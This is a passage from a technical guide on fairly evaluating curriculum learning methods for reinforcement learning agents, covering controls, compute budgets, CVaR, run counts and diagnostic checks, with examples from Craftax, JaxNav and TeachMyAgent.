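If an agent trained with the chosen method becomes capable, the method may not be the reason. The agent might have done just as well with random practice goals, or by practising only the target. To find out, the designer has to train other agents that differ only in how their practice goals are chosen.

The agent's success rate during practice can't show whether the method worked. DISCOVER adjusts its goals so that the agent achieves about half of them, so the rate stays near 50% whether the agent is improving quickly or hardly at all. Curricula also differ in the goals they set, so 60% success under one and 40% under another is no evidence of which agent is better.

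### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Write down the target distribution and draw the test tasks from it before training anything. Use the same test tasks for every method.
2. Use the same agent and learning algorithm throughout, and spend about as much effort on tuning each method.
3. Set a budget of environment steps and computing time. Include whatever a method spends on estimating difficulty or relevance.
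4. Train the chosen method and the controls described below several times each, with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run).
5. Test every agent at regular intervals, in separate episodes whose results don't influence the curriculum.
6. Report success on the target and success on other tasks separately, and show every run.

In Craftax, Pappalardo and colleagues tested each agent on 128 separate episodes per goal. When there was a single target goal, they ran these tests every 15 rounds of choosing practice goals. Separate results for the other goals help explain why an agent failed at its target. An agent that can't place a furnace may have learned to reach sixty other goals or none, and these two failures need different remedies.

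A method can do badly because its target doesn't match the test. Romac and colleagues tested all their walkers on 100 tracks with stump heights spread evenly from 0 to 3. Self-paced learning needed a normal distribution as its target, so they centred one on the middle of the practice range. In the version with mostly impossible tracks, practice heights ranged from 0 to 9, and the researchers considered anything above 3 impossible. The target had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.25, so about 75% of it fell on impossible heights. Self-paced learning did significantly worse than random practice in 11 of 15 experiments, which Romac and colleagues attribute to the mismatch. The flaws that Klink and colleagues later found in the method probably contributed too.

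### Counting the whole cost

Two methods that take similar computing time can use very different numbers of environment steps. For a single robot in JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues measured success rates by running 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps. The 50 training updates that followed used about 6.6 million steps. About 60% of the environment steps were used for measurement, but a run took only 10% longer than random practice (46 minutes instead of 42). Measuring takes little time in such a fast simulator because it doesn't require updating the network.

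In a fast simulator, the designer should match computing time. On a physical robot, where every step takes real time, matching steps makes more sense. Reporting both lets readers judge for themselves.

Rutherford and colleagues' method had its clearest win with four robots, but in that comparison they gave each method the same number of updates instead of the same running time. On one type of graphics card, their method took about 25 hours per run, compared with 18 for ACCEL. With seven more hours, ACCEL might have closed some of the gap.

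Estimating relevance also requires work such as training DISCOVER's extra critics and querying the language model for the Craftax graphs. Counts of steps or computing time don't include the work of writing out the game's rules for the language model.

Tuning can also determine which method wins a comparison. Pappalardo and colleagues tuned the settings their methods shared using only the learning-progress curriculum, so any advantage from tuning went to the method they hoped to beat. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues gave their own method fewer tuning runs (60) than prioritised level replay (90) or ACCEL (270). Both choices make it less likely that the new method won because it was better tuned.

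### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the chosen method does better |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling from the same practice goals | Any varied practice would have worked |
| The target in every episode | The agent didn't need other goals |
| An undirected score with the same learner | Adapting to difficulty or progress was enough |
| Relevance labels shuffled at random | Concentrating on a few goals was enough, whichever they were |

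Every curriculum except the one that practises only the target should include the same minimum amount of target practice. Otherwise a method could outperform the others just by trying the target more often. The places reserved for the target in Craftax served this purpose.

The best undirected control changes only the score. Rutherford and colleagues did this when they replaced the usual regret estimate in prioritised level replay and ACCEL with learnability. Both methods improved, but their own method, which also chooses levels by learnability, still did better. The score and the rest of the algorithm therefore both mattered.

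The designer should also check that the objective doesn't put the control at a disadvantage. As described earlier, learning progress still failed on two Craftax targets when half of the weight went to other goals. When Pappalardo and colleagues applied the same weighting to the curriculum with graphs, its success on wood and furnace dropped substantially. A weighting that helps one method can therefore hurt another, so both methods are worth testing under both weightings.

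The designer needs to shuffle the graph several times because a shuffled graph can be right by luck, as it was in some of the Craftax runs. Suppose that five of 256 goals are useful stepping stones and the graph gives a high score to 20 goals. A random shuffle then gives a high score to at least one of the five about a third of the time. A designer who shuffles only once could easily conclude that the labels don't matter.

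These controls don't show that the method is better than other goal-directed methods. That takes a direct comparison.

### What a benchmark can show

A designer who can't afford to run every method may want to rely on a published benchmark. TeachMyAgent, the 2021 walker benchmark from earlier sections, tests curriculum methods against one difficulty at a time. Romac and colleagues made most tracks impossible by allowing very high stumps, and made half of them trivial by allowing negative heights, which the simulator treats as flat ground. They also varied how much expert knowledge each method received:

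- With no expert knowledge, a method got only the range of possible tracks.
- With low knowledge, it also got the reward that counts as mastering a track.
- With high knowledge, it was also told where the easy tracks were.

This table shows which method had the best average at each of the last two levels and the percentage of test tracks its walkers mastered. ADR (automatic domain randomisation) starts from a single task and widens the range of practice tasks when the agent succeeds at the edges of that range. Covar-GMM is related to ALP-GMM and measures progress by how strongly rewards rise over time.

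| Difficulty | Best with low knowledge | Best with high knowledge | ADR, low knowledge | ADR, high knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tracks impossible | ALP-GMM, 43.5 | ALP-GMM, 48.4 | 7.8 | 45.3 |
| Many tracks trivial | ALP-GMM, 43.0 | Goal GAN, 45.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 |
| Agent loses all its learning twice | ALP-GMM, 41.6 | ALP-GMM, 43.0 | 21.2 | 39.8 |
| Easy and hard tracks scattered | ALP-GMM, 44.2 | ALP-GMM, 42.5 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
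| Different bodies and learning algorithms | Covar-GMM, 32.1 | Covar-GMM, 32.6 | 15.6 | 32.3 |

On mostly impossible tracks, ADR was among the worst methods when it started with a random track and second best when it started with an easy one. A ranking is therefore useful only to a designer who has the same information the ranked methods were given. When easy and hard tracks were scattered across the task space, an easy start didn't help ADR, because impossible tracks blocked its expansion.

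The ranking also depends on when training stops. With high knowledge, Goal GAN had the best results on three of the five difficulties after 5 million steps, but on only one after 20 million. The early part of the learning curves is therefore more relevant to a designer who can train for only a small number of steps.

An average score across body types can hide near-total failure with one of them. In the benchmark's harder environment, the agent's body was a walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee. No method mastered more than 1% of the test tracks with the climber, although the researchers could train good climbers by restricting practice to part of the task space.

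TeachMyAgent is weak evidence about the choice between goal-directed and difficulty-driven exploration, because its walker tests don't treat any particular tracks as the goal. For a goal such as placing a furnace, it can show how methods handle impossible tasks, but not whether they find the intermediate tasks that lead to the goal.

### Success on the worst tasks

An agent can also have a high mean success rate but always fail on a few tasks. Rutherford and colleagues therefore report the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, the agent's mean success rate on the α% of tasks where it does worst. At α = 100, CVaR is the mean over all tasks.

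Suppose two agents face ten equally important tasks. Agent A always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. Agent B succeeds 85% of the time on each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tasks | 90% | 85% |
| Mean over the worst 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Mean over the worst 10% | 0% | 85% |

Agent A is better on average, so a designer who cares about the total number of successes should choose it. A designer who needs a robot to cope with every building it may enter should choose agent B, because it is better on the worst tasks.

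To estimate CVaR, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and ran the agent ten times on each. They picked the levels with the lowest success rates, ran the agent on them again, and reported only the new results, because some levels have low success rates by chance. If an agent had a true success rate of 90% on every level, the worst 1% of levels would average about 58% in the first ten attempts, but new attempts on them would average 90%.

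This measure separated the methods in single-robot JaxNav, where their means were similar. But CVaR is computed on each agent's own worst levels, so it doesn't show whether one agent beats another on the same level. Rutherford and colleagues also compared the agents level by level, counting, for instance, how many levels one agent nearly always solved and the other nearly always failed.

The designer has to exclude impossible tasks before computing CVaR, because if 5% of the tasks are impossible, every agent scores zero on its worst 5%. CVaR is also uninformative while agents still fail most tasks. In the Craftax experiment with all 256 goals, even the best agents failed every attempt at more than half of them, so the mean over the worst half was zero for every method. If there is only one target, the designer can compute CVaR over different versions of the world in which the agent must reach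 it.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same method can end very differently, especially when the agent has to reach one hard target. On the Dungeon target in Craftax, the mean success rate over five runs was 44%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The standard error is therefore 27/√5, or about 12 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 77%. The whole interval is above the 2% from learning progress alone, but it is too wide to estimate the size of the gain precisely.

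More test episodes would hardly narrow this interval. With 128 episodes, the error in measuring one agent's success rate is about 4 percentage points, far less than the differences between runs. More training runs would be a better use of additional computing time.

If both methods use the same seeds, the designer can compare them in pairs. On the skeleton target, the graphs won all five pairs. If two methods were equally fast, one of them would win all five by chance about 6% of the time. With three pairs, this would happen 25% of the time, so even a unanimous result is weak evidence unless the gap is large.

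An average over many tasks varies much less between runs than the result on a single task. When all 256 Craftax goals had equal weight, three runs had a mean of 13% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Three runs may be enough to test a method across many goals, but not on a single goal.

Even 32 runs leave some uncertainty. On the original walking tracks, ALP-GMM mastered 52.1% of the test tracks with no expert knowledge and 47.1% with low knowledge. The method doesn't use the extra information, so the five-point difference was due to chance. Romac and colleagues estimate that testing one method on all the walker difficulties takes about 4,600 GPU-hours, and suggest that users with less computing power could cut the number of runs by two thirds. That would make the standard errors about 1.7 times as large.

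A large benchmark produces some significant differences by chance. Comparing every pair of eight methods takes 28 tests. If the methods were all equally good, one or two of those tests would, on average, show a significant difference at the 5% level.

### Finding out what went wrong

When the results are disappointing, the first thing to look at is what the agent practised. Fele, Babič and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Curriculum Learning Algorithms using Computational Creativity Inspired Metrics*, propose several measures for this. The most useful one here, which they call typicality, is

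typicality = 1 − H(practice, target)

where H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a list of goals, it is

H = √( 1 − Σ √(p·q) )

where p and q are here the shares of a goal in practice and in the target. If the target gives equal weight to four goals and the agent practises only one of them, the sum is √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, so H is 0.71 and typicality is 0.29. Fele and colleagues also measure surprise, which is the distance between the practice distributions in two successive periods. A curriculum with low surprise and low typicality has stopped changing before reaching the target.

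Low typicality isn't always a fault. An agent that practises making pickaxes so that it can later place a furnace has a typicality of zero if the furnace is the only target. So the designer also needs to check whether the agent is improving at goals that lead to the target.

It also helps to measure success again on the goals that the curriculum currently favours. Rutherford and colleagues did this in JaxNav and found that agents already solved the levels stored by prioritised level replay about 85% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the levels selected by their own method.

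Stored estimates can also be out of date. In the walker tests where the agent lost everything it had learned, ALP-GMM soon brought it back to its earlier level, but Goal GAN didn't. Romac and colleagues think this was probably because Goal GAN's store of "medium" goals still contained tracks that were now much too hard for the agent.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Practice success is near one half, but target success stays at zero | The goals have suitable difficulty but don't lead to the target | Track success on known stepping stones, and compare with a curriculum that favours them |
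| Practice collapses onto a few goals early on | The goal generator has lost variety, or noise looks like progress | Retest those goals with new episodes, then increase the share of random goals |
| Practice success is near 100%, but the agent has stopped improving | The score favours goals that the agent has mastered | Compare the scores with newly measured success rates |
| The range of practice stops growing | Impossible tasks surround the current ones, or the first tasks were too hard | Test the agent on random tasks outside the range |
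| The agent forgets a skill and doesn't relearn it | The difficulty estimates are out of date | Discard old results and measure again |
| The gain vanishes when relevance labels are shuffled | The labels contain useful information, as intended | Remove the strongest links one at a time to see which ones matter |
| The gain survives shuffling | Concentrated practice is enough, or the shuffle kept a useful link | Repeat with several new shuffles and inspect the successful runs |
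| Success is high in training levels but low in real use | The curriculum changed the odds of something the agent can't see | Test with those hidden facts at their true frequency |
| Recordings show the agent achieving a goal, but its measured success is low | The test of success misses some cases | Check the test against recorded episodes |

The last problem occurred in Craftax, where the program that checked for success sometimes failed to register that an arrow or spell had killed a cow, bat or snail.
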